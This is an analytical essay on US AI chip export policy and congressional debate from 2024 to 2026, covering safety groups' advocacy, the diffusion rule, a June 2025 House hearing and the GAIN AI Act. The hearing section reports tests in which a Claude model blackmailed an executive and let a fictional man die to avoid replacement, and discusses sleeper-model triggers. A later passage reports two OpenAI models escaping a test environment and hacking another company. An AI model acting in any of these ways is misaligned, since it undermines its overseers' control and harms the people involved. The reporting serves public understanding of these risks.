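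Nine days after the House passed the cloud bill, six people from five organizations wrote to House and Senate leaders of both parties to support the two bills. They were Satya Thallam, a senior vice president at ARI, two people from the Foundation for American Innovation, and one each from the Bull Moose Project, the Institute for Progress and the National Security Institute. They described their organizations as protecting national security and economic competitiveness by "securing American dominance" in AI and other advanced technologies. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Coalition Letter* (2024) gives the full text.

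The signers wrote that the United States and China were competing for "global supremacy in AI", and they wanted to keep advanced American technology from the People's Liberation Army. They argued that the chip controls had already hobbled China's AI industry, but that Chinese companies were getting around them by renting chips in the cloud. They also observed that America led in satellites and AI chips, whose export it controlled fairly strictly, but had lost ground in solar panels and electric vehicles, which it had not controlled as strictly. This comparison does not show that the controls helped, because a government is more likely to restrict exports of technology in which its companies already lead.

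In the letter, the signers also answered the objection about open models. They said that they supported open-source AI and would oppose any effort to undermine it, and that BIS already exempted open-source technology. This only partly answered the ACLU, which was concerned about models with some restrictions on their use. The signers added that developers would not build open-source systems specialized for something like bioweapons. But the ENFORCE Act also covered models that someone could foreseeably modify for a dangerous purpose. Models with public weights are the easiest to modify, and buyers in China can download them without a license.

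The letter named bioweapon design and offensive cyber operations among the dangers of future AI models but left out loss of control, which was in the text of both bills. The Foundation for American Innovation had been willing to mention loss of control in August, when it listed evasion of human control among the risks the ENFORCE Act covered, in an essay that was otherwise about the race with China.

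Two months later, ARI signed a letter to the same four leaders that did mention it. The letter of November 21, which SIIA (2024) published and signed, warned of "misaligned autonomous AI agents" alongside fraud, hacking, terrorism and bioweapons. CAIP and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, also signed. The signers asked Congress to pass bills on AI research, government use of AI and long-term federal work on safety standards. They mentioned China only in a list of problems for the next Congress.

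Both letters went to the same leaders, so the difference more likely comes from the subject and the other signers. No public document shows who drafted the September letter or whether anyone asked to leave out loss of control. ARI told congressional leaders about that risk on another occasion, so it was not hiding its concern. But the case for authority over frontier models in the September letter rested on beating China and preventing misuse.

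ARI also used the language of a race in its own statements. In MacKenzie's *ARI Endorses GOP Compromise on U.S.-China Investment*, Thallam supported limits on American investment in Chinese technology and spoke of "America winning the 21st Century technology race". He added no disclaimer like the one Zvi Mowshowitz later attached to his own argument about winning, and given ARI's principles, he may well have meant what he said.

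### The diffusion rule

BIS released the diffusion rule on January 13, 2025, a week before Trump took office. It was meant to stop Chinese companies from getting advanced chips through other countries, while still letting American companies sell abroad. The Biden administration had been negotiating access case by case. One deal took months and required the Emirati company G42 to divest from Chinese firms and remove its Huawei equipment before it could get Nvidia chips. The new rule replaced much of this negotiation with three tiers of countries, as the Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) explains.

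| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan | Almost unrestricted |
| 2 | Most of the world, including India and almost two dozen NATO members | About 50,000 chips per country through 2027, or twice that with a US agreement; approved companies could get more |
| 3 | Adversaries, including China | Effectively none, as before |

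Large cloud companies could get a single authorization to build data centers in most of the world. To qualify, they had to keep at least 75 percent of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries, and no more than 7 percent in any one other country. American companies also had to keep at least half of their controlled chips in the United States.

The diffusion rule included the first export control on model weights. It applied to closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if training had taken at least 10²⁶ operations. No model had yet met these conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open one, so the threshold would rise as open models improved. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) also promised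 security conditions for storing the most advanced models. It gave weapons, cyberattacks and human rights abuses as reasons for the rule, but not loss of control.

By a rough calculation, a middle-tier country could have trained a model at the threshold of 10²⁶ operations by using its whole allocation of 50,000 chips for about two months. If each chip did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a plausible rate for Nvidia's H100, all 50,000 would do 2 × 10¹⁹ a second and reach the threshold in about 58 days. The cap would have mattered more for much larger training runs, or for a country that also needed its chips to serve customers.

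Counting training operations is easier than testing for dangerous capabilities, but it is a poor measure of what a model can do. The ENFORCE Act would have let officials consider capabilities directly. But BIS issued the diffusion rule under the 2018 export law, so it evidently believed it could control model weights without the bill. A new statute might still have made that authority clearer and harder to challenge.

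### Hardball, then withdrawal

On January 2, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi had urged the Commerce Department to go ahead with the rule. In the House Select Committee on China's *Letter to Secretary Raimondo Calling For Redlines* (2025), they also asked the department to deny advanced chips to any country with a Chinese military base. ARI joined them days later, citing their letter. "We have to play hardball with our adversaries on AI," Carson said in MacKenzie's *ARI Urges Commerce to Release Strong Export Control Framework*. He predicted that Big Tech would "whine and moan".

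When the rule came out, Carson compared the most advanced AI to missile blueprints, which America would not send to countries collaborating with China. He also said, in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *ARI Applauds New AI Export Control Framework*, that officials still had to update export controls "to account for open AI models". Four months earlier, his vice president had signed a letter telling Congress that worries about the ENFORCE Act's effect on open-source AI were unfounded. Carson did not say what he would change, but his remark suggests that ARI was more concerned about open models than the letter indicated.

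Nvidia and Oracle opposed the rule, arguing that most of the world would turn to Chinese suppliers if American chips became too hard to buy. Biden officials replied that China was still short of advanced chips and had shown no ability to export many.

The Trump administration sided with the rule's critics. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) criticized the rule for burdening American companies and damaging relations with dozens of countries it had put in the second tier. In MacKenzie's *Commerce to Repeal AI Export Controls, Hints at Replacement*, Carson called the rule "an important step forward" and urged Trump to plug the leaks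 that let adversaries get American AI.

Moolenaar changed his position. In an August 2026 letter as chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026), he called the decision not to enforce the rule "an important action" because the rule had threatened exports of American AI to allies. He still wanted strict enforcement of other chip controls, but a safety group that had counted on him to support the control on model weights would have lost that support.

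BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), and noted that it had never been enforced. The same regulation addressed the problem behind the 2024 cloud bill by restricting chip exports to overseas data centers that remotely supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China and other arms-embargoed countries. None of its main provisions replaced the control on model weights.

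## The June 2025 House hearing on the Chinese Communist Party and AI

After Trump returned to office, safety groups needed a new way to explain why their work mattered. Advice on this had begun to circulate in AI safety soon after the 2024 election. It was to pursue projects that served American security and economic interests as well as safety, avoid proposals that openly cut against those interests, and expect little from treaties concerned only with AI safety. One suggested project was monitoring chip supplies to reduce smuggling to China, which would also build the government's expertise.

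By February 2025, some groups were publicly describing AI safety in terms of competition with China or other goals the administration shared, according to Tech Brew's *Governments are backing off AI safety concerns*. Varun Krovi of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund said that chip export controls and federal support for American chipmaking would make AI safer and fit the administration's commitment to innovation. Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Institute mentioned a "strategic advantage over China" along with preventing catastrophic risks.

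Chip manufacturing was already among his group's priorities, but Krovi was now presenting it as an AI safety measure. One safety argument for export controls is that they leave fewer developers building AI, whereas chip factories would give American companies more chips to train with. The argument also might not please the White House, which was planning to fire staff at both the chip subsidy program and the US AI Safety Institute. The Responsible AI Institute, another nonprofit, reacted differently that week, backing away from policy advocacy to build risk management tools for its corporate members.

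### Three witnesses

The House select committee on China held a hearing on June 25, 2025, titled "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". In *Chairman Moolenaar Calls Hearing on Securing America's Edge* (2025), the committee billed it as being about the "AI Arms Race". The transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), opens with Moolenaar, the chairman, declaring a new Cold War and promoting his bill to verify the location of advanced chips.

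Thomas Mahnken, who runs the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defense think tank, spoke first. He said America could fail either by slowing down out of fear until China overtook it or by carelessly letting China take its innovations and data. In his written statement, *Testimony Before Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party*, Mahnken (2025) accepted that government should regulate new technology "where necessary". But he told the committee he worried more that the country would not go fast enough.

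Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network said the United States was in two races. The first was with China for economic and military advantage, and he said America should win it. The second was the race to superintelligence, which he described as humanity against time, because people might lose control of such a system whoever built it. He proposed to "protect, promote, and prepare," which meant keeping American technology from China, spreading it at home and among allies, and getting ready for superintelligence.

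Beall (2025) had made the same argument more bluntly in *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk to technologists published on May 31. He said that AGI mattered more than competition with China. His written testimony to the committee (Beall, 2025) was milder, and he changed it again when he spoke.

| Subject | May talk | Written testimony | Opening statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race to superintelligence | Cannot be won, only survived | Cannot be won, only survived | Line dropped |
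| Agreement with China | A "grand bargain" and a treaty | Perhaps a treaty, after a narrow dialogue | A narrow dialogue if uncontrollable AI seems imminent |
| Testing for loss of control | A classified government program | Not mentioned | A classified government program |
| Chip controls | Needed, but perhaps too late | Only a general call to protect American technology | Cited an estimate of 100,000 chips smuggled to China in a year |
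| Nationalizing AI development | An option to prepare | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Beall also softened "existential crisis" in the written testimony to "crisis" and added China as his example of a hostile nation. No public document explains these changes. They made the speech more hawkish than the written testimony, but they also added a specific request for Congress to provide oversight. He did not say whether AI companies would have to take part in the testing program.

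Later he thanked Ashley Hinson, an Iowa Republican, for saying "weaponize" instead of "misuse", because strong language helped people understand the stakes. In the same answer he asked for the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that covered renting chips through the cloud and had expired in January. He also wanted Congress to consider when an open model becomes too dangerous to publish.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, said that winning the race to build powerful AI was "necessary, but not sufficient", because America also had to get safety right. He expected such AI as early as late 2026. His best-known evidence was a test in which Anthropic gave its Claude Opus 4 model access to a fictional company's emails. The emails implied that an executive was about to replace the model and was having an affair. In some runs, Claude threatened to reveal the affair to avoid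 being replaced. Clark said that models from every major AI lab did similar things when tested, though nobody had yet seen this outside an experiment. He concluded that America could manage the risk at home but not in China.

The figures in Clark's written statement support the second half of that conclusion better than the first. *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's updated R1 model refused only 4 of 24 questions about biological weapons that experts rated as concerning, while two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12. But on separate tests about designing and acquiring pandemic pathogens, R1 scored about 22 out of 100 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored over 80. Claude Sonnet 4 therefore had much more potentially dangerous knowledge, and the Claude 4 models still answered about half of the concerning questions. DeepSeek was more careless, but its model was also further from being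 capable enough for that carelessness to lead to catastrophe.

Clark asked for tighter chip controls and for limits on exporting some model weights. Anthropic was still lobbying for tighter chip controls in 2026. He also wanted more federal capacity to test models, through the renamed AI Safety Institute, and faster adoption of AI across government. Anthropic already let the government test its models before release, but the agreement was voluntary and left the company free to decide when to release them.

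### What the members asked

Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, played a film clip that he introduced as *The Matrix* to show an AI army that had escaped human control. He said that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released until it was known to be safe, and announced that he was working on an AGI Safety Act that would require AGI to be "aligned with human values" and to obey the laws that apply to people. He then asked Clark about another Anthropic experiment, in which a model had let a fictional man die rather than be replaced. Clark confirmed the result and said the company tested its models in extreme scenarios to study and publish what they did.

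Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked whether the blackmail test should worry him. Clark said no, because American companies did this research and published it, whereas nobody would know if a Chinese model behaved the same way. Dunn then asked about "sleeper" models that behave normally for months and then change. Clark said Anthropic had shown that someone could build a trigger for such a change into a model, and that checking one model for it might take a team a month. Dunn replied, "I am not sure I feel a lot better." Publishing the research tells the public about the problem, but Clark had not said that anyone could fix it.

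Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked about AI systems that do their own research and development. Clark answered that you would not want a model that occasionally tries blackmail designing its successor. Moran also asked what line the Chinese must not be allowed to cross. Beall named the point at which a system can build its own successors, and said government testing had to start there. He did not limit the danger to Chinese systems.

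Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, came closest to addressing Beall's second race. She asked whether any country, "including our own", could lose control of its AI and create an independent actor the whole world would have to deal with. She had used her time on other questions, so she asked for written answers.

Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed an agreement with China like the Geneva Conventions to limit the most extreme uses of AI. He thought America still had to win the race, because it would be hard to set rules if it were behind. Mahnken said the two countries were very far from such an agreement. Beall suggested three subjects: AI's effect on the military balance, autonomous weapons, and superintelligence, though time ran out as he reached the third.

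Two members asked about rules for American companies. Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, raised a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Beall said that thousands of state bills would slow America in its competition with China, but that polls showed the public wanted guardrails. He preferred federal rules that would preempt, or override, state laws. Clark also wanted a federal framework, and told Moulton that without one, Congress should keep state action as an option.

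Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked whether some high-risk AI should face mandatory third-party checks, even if these only verified that a company had followed its own standards. Clark thought it was too early to require them. He said government and industry should first agree on tests, ideally within a year, and then consider whether voluntary testing was enough.

### An audience for safety, or safety in the service of winning

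Shakeel Hashim found the hearing encouraging. In Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, he wrote that members had shown an awareness of AGI that would have been unthinkable months before, and that they had paid substantive attention to safety even though the hearing focused on beating China. Peter Wildeford, another AI commentator, called the hearing the most serious discussion of AGI in the history of Congress.

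The questions support them, particularly those from Republicans. Dunn and Moran had plainly read or heard about the research, and Dusty Johnson of South Dakota said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of" many of his colleagues. It would have been difficult to get that reaction from Republicans in 2025 at a hearing on an AI licensing agency.

Safety advocates may not have needed a China hearing to reach these members. Krishnamoorthi mentioned an earlier meeting with Clark, and the AI Policy Network had been holding private dinners for members of Congress. Hashim also pointed to recent warnings about AI that the Democrats Chris Murphy and Pete Buttigieg had made outside the committee. The hearing put the members' concerns on the record, but some members had probably formed theirs beforehand.

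Zvi Mowshowitz was less impressed in *Congress Asks Better Questions*. He thought most of the discussion assumed that what mattered was whether democracies won. He praised Beall for separating the two races but accused Clark of repeatedly holding back what Anthropic knew about the danger. The answer to Khanna especially frustrated him because he thought it should have been "yes". He still considered the hearing a start.

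Clark presented safety as a way to win, but he acknowledged a tradeoff between safety and speed when a member suggested a rule that would bind Anthropic. When Johnson asked whether getting safety right would slow America down, Clark said there was no tradeoff so far, because safer products sell better, as seat belts and airbags had helped sell cars. Mowshowitz broadly agreed about current AI, though he expected real tradeoffs later. When Khanna then proposed mandatory checks, Clark said the question showed the difficulty of weighing safety against moving as fast as possible.

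Clark gave Moran a similar justification for work on the safety of automated research: "or else, you will lose the race". That argument gives a hawk no reason to support a measure that would reduce America's lead. When Johnson asked whether too much emphasis on safety might slow the country down, Mahnken could therefore answer "Absolutely" without rejecting anything Clark had said.

The setting may also have limited how much Clark could comfortably say. Hinson brought up the ties of some Anthropic staff to Open Philanthropy and the Biden administration, and asked how the company managed conflicts of interest. Clark replied that Anthropic had a simple goal, to win the race and make reliable technology. If he had said that the race itself was dangerous, he would have confirmed her suspicion.

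Beall did better at keeping the two ideas apart, though his best statement, that nobody could win a race to superintelligence, was in his written testimony. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, told the hearing that the first country to reach superintelligence would probably become the superpower of the century and set the rules for everyone else. He put his question to Clark, not Beall. Clark objected to the comparison with the Manhattan Project, because private companies were building AI, and then agreed that the chips and energy should be in America. Nobody told Torres that the first country to build superintelligence might lose control of it.

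Press coverage could narrow the message further. Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race* quoted all three witnesses but left out the blackmail test, Beall's remarks on a race to superintelligence and his proposed testing program. Its readers learned mainly that safety might get in the way of beating China. On balance, the hearing's audience was unusually attentive to loss of control, but the witnesses' case was much better suited to passing chip controls than to regulating American companies.

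### After the hearing

Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi, LaHood and Torres sponsored the only bill introduced with the hearing, U.S. Congress' *No Adversarial AI Act* (2025), which would keep federal agencies from using Chinese and Russian models. The bill tracker wtfvote.us' *No Adversarial AI Act* (2025) lists no action after the bill's referral to committee that day. Part of the idea may have survived in the defense act of December 2025, which, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025), prohibited the acquisition of certain foreign AI technologies.

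There is no sign that Krishnamoorthi ever introduced the AGI Safety Act. The committee returned to AI in April 2026 to examine Chinese theft of American technology. *Transcript of Representative André Carson's Opening Statement*, published by his office, lists witnesses from the Brookings Institution, the Silverado Policy Accelerator and the America First Policy Institute, but none from a safety group.

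Exactly a year after the hearing, Moran introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which would make developers of the most advanced models report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents to the Commerce Department. His office's announcement, *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, warned of systems "accelerating their own development", the subject he had raised with Clark and Beall. In July he and the California Democrat Ted Lieu introduced a bill, supported by the AI Policy Network, that would let the government order dangerous AI systems shut down. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) linked that bill to a more recent cause, OpenAI's disclosure days earlier that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company. The hearing may have helped interest Moran in the subject, but he has not said so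 publicly.

By April 2026, members were raising the most serious risks even outside hearings on China. At a House Oversight subcommittee roundtable that month, the Arizona Republican Eli Crane asked whether the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction". Beall was also on the panel. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Dave Min's office, summarizes his remarks in one sentence, saying he warned that America could lose its competitive edge if Congress failed to act on national security.

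## The GAIN AI Act and Nvidia's campaign against its backers

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China. Nvidia had designed the H20, which was weaker than the chips it sold at home, to stay within American export limits. By July the administration had changed its mind, and in August Trump confirmed that Nvidia would give the government 15 percent of the revenue from these sales. He said he had wanted 20 percent, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had talked him down. In Fortune's *‘We negotiated a little deal’* (2025), Krishnamoorthi of the House China committee accused the government of gambling with national security to raise money. Derek Scissors, a China specialist at the conservative American Enterprise Institute, considered the fee an unconstitutional export tax.

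The deal soon met resistance in China. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62* reports that Chinese regulators urged companies to suspend their orders after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack". But Trump had also suggested he might allow sales of a cut-down chip from Blackwell, Nvidia's newest line, so hawks in Congress had a bigger possible sale to worry about.

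Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican and one of the Senate's leading China hawks, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act. It would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. The Senate included the act in the draft defense bill it released on September 2.

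### How the bill worked

The September text, printed in the Congressional Record's *Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025* (2025), defined an advanced chip by its performance. One measure multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can do each second by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. The H20 does about 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores 2,368, just below one of the bill's thresholds, 2,400. But the bill also covered any chip that could exchange data with its memory at 1,400 gigabytes a second or more. The H20's rate is about 4,000, so the bill would still have covered it, as Tom's Hardware's *'Doomer science fiction'* (2025) pointed out.

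A seller would have needed a license to export such a chip anywhere except to countries on three existing lists of mostly friendly governments. A stricter test would have applied to countries under a comprehensive American arms embargo, including China. It would also have applied to any country that American intelligence believed was hosting, or planned to host, a military or intelligence base linked to an embargoed country.

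To sell to those countries, a company had to announce the planned sale, with its price and quantity, where American buyers could see it. It then had to wait at least 15 business days and give preference to any American who wanted the chips on the same terms. In its license application, it had to certify that it had done this, that it had no backlog of American orders for the same or comparable chips, and that it did not expect the sale to create one or to use up production capacity that American customers needed. It also had to certify that foreign buyers were not getting a better deal. BIS had to deny any application that lacked the certification and could still deny one that included it.

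Tom's Hardware warned that the bill would also end all exports of more powerful chips such as the H100, even to allies. That warning relied on a "sense of Congress" passage, which states an opinion and binds nobody. Still, the license requirement covered far more of the world than China, and Banks and Warren narrowed it in a revised bill on November 6. Their new cosponsors were the Republicans Tom Cotton and Dave McCormick and the Democrats Chuck Schumer and Chris Coons. The U.S. Senate's *Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025* (2025) made these main changes:

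| Subject | September amendment | November bill |
|---|---|---|
| Sales needing a license | To every country outside the friendly lists | To companies based in China and about two dozen other countries, or with parent companies there |
| Chips not made or marketed for data centers | Covered if powerful enough | Exempt |
| Backlog | Left undefined | Documented American orders that the seller could not fill in a normal time |
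| Public notice | Had to give price and quantity | Could leave out prices, customers and contract terms |
| American companies' own data centers abroad | No special treatment | Exempt from some existing license rules if the company kept most of its compute at home and met security and ownership conditions |

Neither version required an AI developer to test a model or report an incident. The bill would have moved some chips from Chinese buyers to American ones without reducing the world's supply, and so held China back by helping American companies build faster.

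### The case for American customers

ARI argued for that. When the draft came out, Carson said that every advanced chip sold abroad was one the country could not use "to accelerate American R&D and economic growth", according to MacKenzie's *Senate NDAA Includes US-First AI Chip Sales Provision*. On September 9, Carson and Oren Cass, the founder of American Compass, sent Senate leaders a letter, which ARI published (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025).

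Carson and Cass based most of their case on scarcity. They called computing power the "jet fuel" of American innovation and said startups and universities were at the back of the line for it. In late 2024, buyers had booked Nvidia's Blackwell chips about 12 months ahead. Chips for China needed the same memory and packaging capacity, so more sales there would mean fewer chips for Americans. Carson and Cass also cited reports that smugglers had taken at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's best chips into China in three months. The reports were good evidence of Chinese demand but did not show that any particular American buyer had gone without chips.

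The two men assured senators that the bill did not restrict exports to partners and allies. The certification did not apply to most of those countries, but the September text would still have required a license for sales to partners outside the friendly lists. On security, the letter described advanced chips as the backbone of technology with both civilian and military uses. It did not mention loss of control over AI, accidents or catastrophic misuse.

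A second letter came at the end of October, in the week that Trump met Xi Jinping. Its signers included Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term; Chris McGuire, who had helped design the Biden administration's chip controls; David Feith, formerly of the National Security Council; Stewart Baker, a former homeland security official; Carson, a former undersecretary of the Army; and Cass. ARI's announcement was again about the economy and national security. "If we want our labs to develop the best AI, the solution is easy," Carson said in MacKenzie's *National Security Leaders Urge Congress to Pass GAIN AI Act*, referring to selling the chips to American labs first.

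The Center for AI Safety Action Fund made a similar pitch. Its policy lead, Brian McGrail, called the bill "America First, for AI" in Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*. Even the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, written for readers interested in AI safety, discussed the H20 deal without mentioning loss of control. It reported the legal and security objections and suggested renting chips to China rather than selling them, because Washington could cut off access later.

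ARI may have believed its whole argument, but the argument gave senators no reason to want American labs to be more careful with the extra chips. A senator could accept all of it and conclude that those labs should train larger models as soon as possible.

### "Doomer science fiction"

Nvidia brought up AI risk, which the letter to the Senate had not mentioned. In early September a spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that the Biden diffusion rule had been "based on doomer science fiction" and should not be revived, and accused "pundits" of feeding Congress fake news about chip supply in order to overturn Trump's AI plan. "Doomer" is a mocking name for people who think AI might destroy humanity. Nvidia had applied it to the old rule, but in another statement it called the GAIN AI Act "just another variation" of that rule.

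On September 9, the date of ARI's letter, The New York Times (2025) reported that Nvidia was telling people in Washington that the bill came from left-wing paranoia spread by AI doomers. The charge shocked the bill's Republican supporters. Its sponsor, Banks, was a conservative Republican who had already argued for the bill on the podcast of Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. Banks called it "simply an American first amendment", according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). He said China could have the chips only if no Americans were waiting for them.

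Banks later questioned Nvidia's motives in turn. He told the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Sen. Banks ‘Very Suspicious’ Of Nvidia Opposition To Bill Restricting Chip Sales* that he could not see why the company would spend millions of dollars fighting something so sensible. Nvidia had a clear commercial reason, since it could earn billions from Chinese buyers. MacKenzie, ARI's spokesman, told Transformer that AI companies also had a commercial reason for keeping quiet, because if they offended Nvidia, it could "move you to the back of the line".

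The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* looked for a more direct link between Banks and the safety movement and found that his office had hosted a fellow from the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Horizon places technology specialists in government and began with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy. During the fellowship, Banks's and Warren's offices wrote letters about Nvidia's relationship with China. Banks's office would not say whether the fellow had worked on the GAIN AI Act. Horizon said that it took no policy positions and that host offices directed its fellows' work. The timing makes it possible that the fellow helped with the bill, but it doesn't show that anyone at Horizon or Open Philanthropy asked for it, and Banks had many reasons of his own to introduce it.

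### Whether the chips were scarce

Nvidia's main factual claim was that the bill solved "a problem that does not exist". The company said it never deprived American customers to serve foreign ones, and that selling the H20 did not affect its supply of better chips. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had said in July that there were more than enough chips for the next couple of years. But Huang had told investors in August that "everything's sold out", and ARI quoted him in its letter. Nvidia then distinguished chips for sale from chips for rent in the cloud. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst, agreed that the two were separate and thought waits of several months might be normal for such complex products.

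Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) disagreed, telling Transformer that demand for Nvidia chips had far exceeded supply since 2022, so any chip sold to China would have left one fewer for other customers. McGrail added that Nvidia could make more Blackwell chips instead of H20s, because both used the same components and factories. Nvidia's assurance about the H20 was therefore hard to accept if production was already at its limit, though it could have been true of unsold chips already in stock.

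Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) offered better evidence against a chip shortage. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, had said in October that the company had been short of space or power, not chips. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also thought power might be the bottleneck, perhaps followed by chips. Both companies backed the bill anyway. A company waiting for electricity may still want first claim on the chips it will need later, but its position is different from that of the startups and universities in ARI's letter.

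ARI had a good reply to Nvidia. If chips were plentiful, the company could fill every American order and then sell to China, so the bill would cost it little. By the same logic, the bill would hardly restrict China once supply caught up. If Nvidia could make 100 chips, the bill would allow none to go to China when Americans wanted 110, but 20 when Americans wanted only 80. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a supporter, wrote that the bill was designed to deny chip sales to China and, a few paragraphs later, that it "does not even stop this from happening". These could both be true, the first during a shortage and the second after it ended. The safety reasons for keeping chips from China do not depend on American demand, so a safety group should have preferred an ordinary export ban.

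Thomas Howell, a trade lawyer writing in CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI*, called the bill protectionist because it would ration older chips that he said posed no threat to national security. He also expected the paperwork to delay deliveries to both American and foreign customers. Brookings argued that a Chinese buyer would offer less for chips if an American buyer could take them after the deal was agreed, and that officials would judge a seller's forecasts with hindsight.

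In *GAIN or Lose act?*, published by the free-market advocacy group Americans for Prosperity, the group's Mario Ottero emphasized the cost of designing chips. A company spends billions on the first chip and much less on each one after that, so foreign sales help pay for the next generation. Ottero also cited research in which companies facing export restrictions responded by innovating more, and an industry estimate that the bill would extend restrictions to more than 140 new countries.

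Fedasiuk answered several of these points in *The White House Risks Squandering Its Own AI Leadership* (2025). He said the revised bill would speed up exports to allies by exempting trusted American companies that built data centers abroad. He also reversed the argument about market share, saying that each American chip sold in China would free up a Huawei chip for export. The revisions dealt with most of the complaint about 140 countries and part of Brookings' complaint about disclosure. The problem with forecasts remained, because a seller still had to certify that it could not reasonably foresee a backlog over the next 12 months.

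### How the bill fell out of the defense act

The House passed its own defense bill on September 10 without the GAIN AI Act, as the law firm Akin noted in *House Advances NDAA With AI Provisions* (2025). Supporters therefore had to get the act through the Senate and then persuade negotiators from both chambers to keep it.

In late September, David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, urged Republican senators to drop the GAIN AI Act, according to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). The administration wanted to flood world markets with American chips and thought the bill would undermine that plan and its recent deals on sales to China. Sacks warned that China was quickly reducing its dependence on American chips and that export controls could hand the market, and the AI race, to Huawei. Banks also wanted America to win, but he measured that by who had the chips,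 not by market share as Sacks did.

Sacks initially failed to stop the GAIN AI Act. On October 9 the Senate passed its defense bill 77 to 20, with the act in a package of amendments regarded as noncontroversial. Senators did not vote on the chip measure separately, so the tally is weak evidence of how many would have defied the White House over it. Carson said it was "a badge of honor to put the U.S. first". Three weeks later Moolenaar, the chairman of the House China committee, introduced a companion bill and called it "an America First Chip Policy in action", according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Chip Export Controls Backed by House After Trump-Xi Talks* (2025).

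The White House then had its congressional staff back Sacks. On November 19, Axios' *White House moves to block bill restricting AI chip exports* (2025) reported, citing four sources, that administration officials were calling important lawmakers, including House Majority Leader Steve Scalise, and telling them to oppose the bill. On December 3, Huang met Trump in Washington and visited the Speaker's office. That day, Bloomberg reported that lawmakers had left the measure out of the defense bill. Transport Topics carried the story as *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*.

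Congressional negotiators removed the GAIN AI Act after the White House and Nvidia had both lobbied against it. Neither Axios nor Bloomberg identified the member who made the final decision. The bill's absence from the House version was probably not enough to cause its removal. Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025) reported that limits on American investment in Chinese technology, also missing from the House version, were likely to survive. The final defense act passed the Senate on December 17 without the GAIN AI Act. By then Trump had already agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. In the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), Banks said the administration had put the bill's core principles into its rule for those sales.

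### What the doomer label changed

Nvidia's attack did not visibly drive away any of the bill's supporters. Cotton, the third-ranking Republican in the Senate, endorsed the bill on September 11, two days after the Times story, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Jim Banks’ AI Chip Legislation Opens Rift Between China Hawks, Industry Leaders* (2025). Pottinger and the other former officials were at least willing to be seen with a safety group, since they signed their letter with Carson the following month, when his group's part in the campaign was public.

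It is harder to show that the attack brought the two sides closer. Cotton and Moolenaar were hawks on China long before Nvidia started talking about doomers, and neither needed ARI's argument to oppose chip sales. The limits of the hawks' support had more to do with Trump. In late September, Axios' *Congress blinks on AI and China national security fears* (2025) found that most hawks had stopped short of challenging him over his chip deals. Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025) said the bill's "America first" framing was designed to appeal to his administration. The administration opposed the bill anyway, and its reported reasons concerned markets rather than effective altruists.

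The attack also can't explain why ARI left AI risk out of its case. Carson's first statement, on September 2, came before Nvidia's reply and was about American growth and security. After that reply, ARI had even less reason to bring up loss of control. Banks was telling Republicans that this was an America First bill, and a safety group warning about uncontrollable AI would have helped Nvidia argue that it wasn't.

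## The Chip Security Act and the tracking of chips

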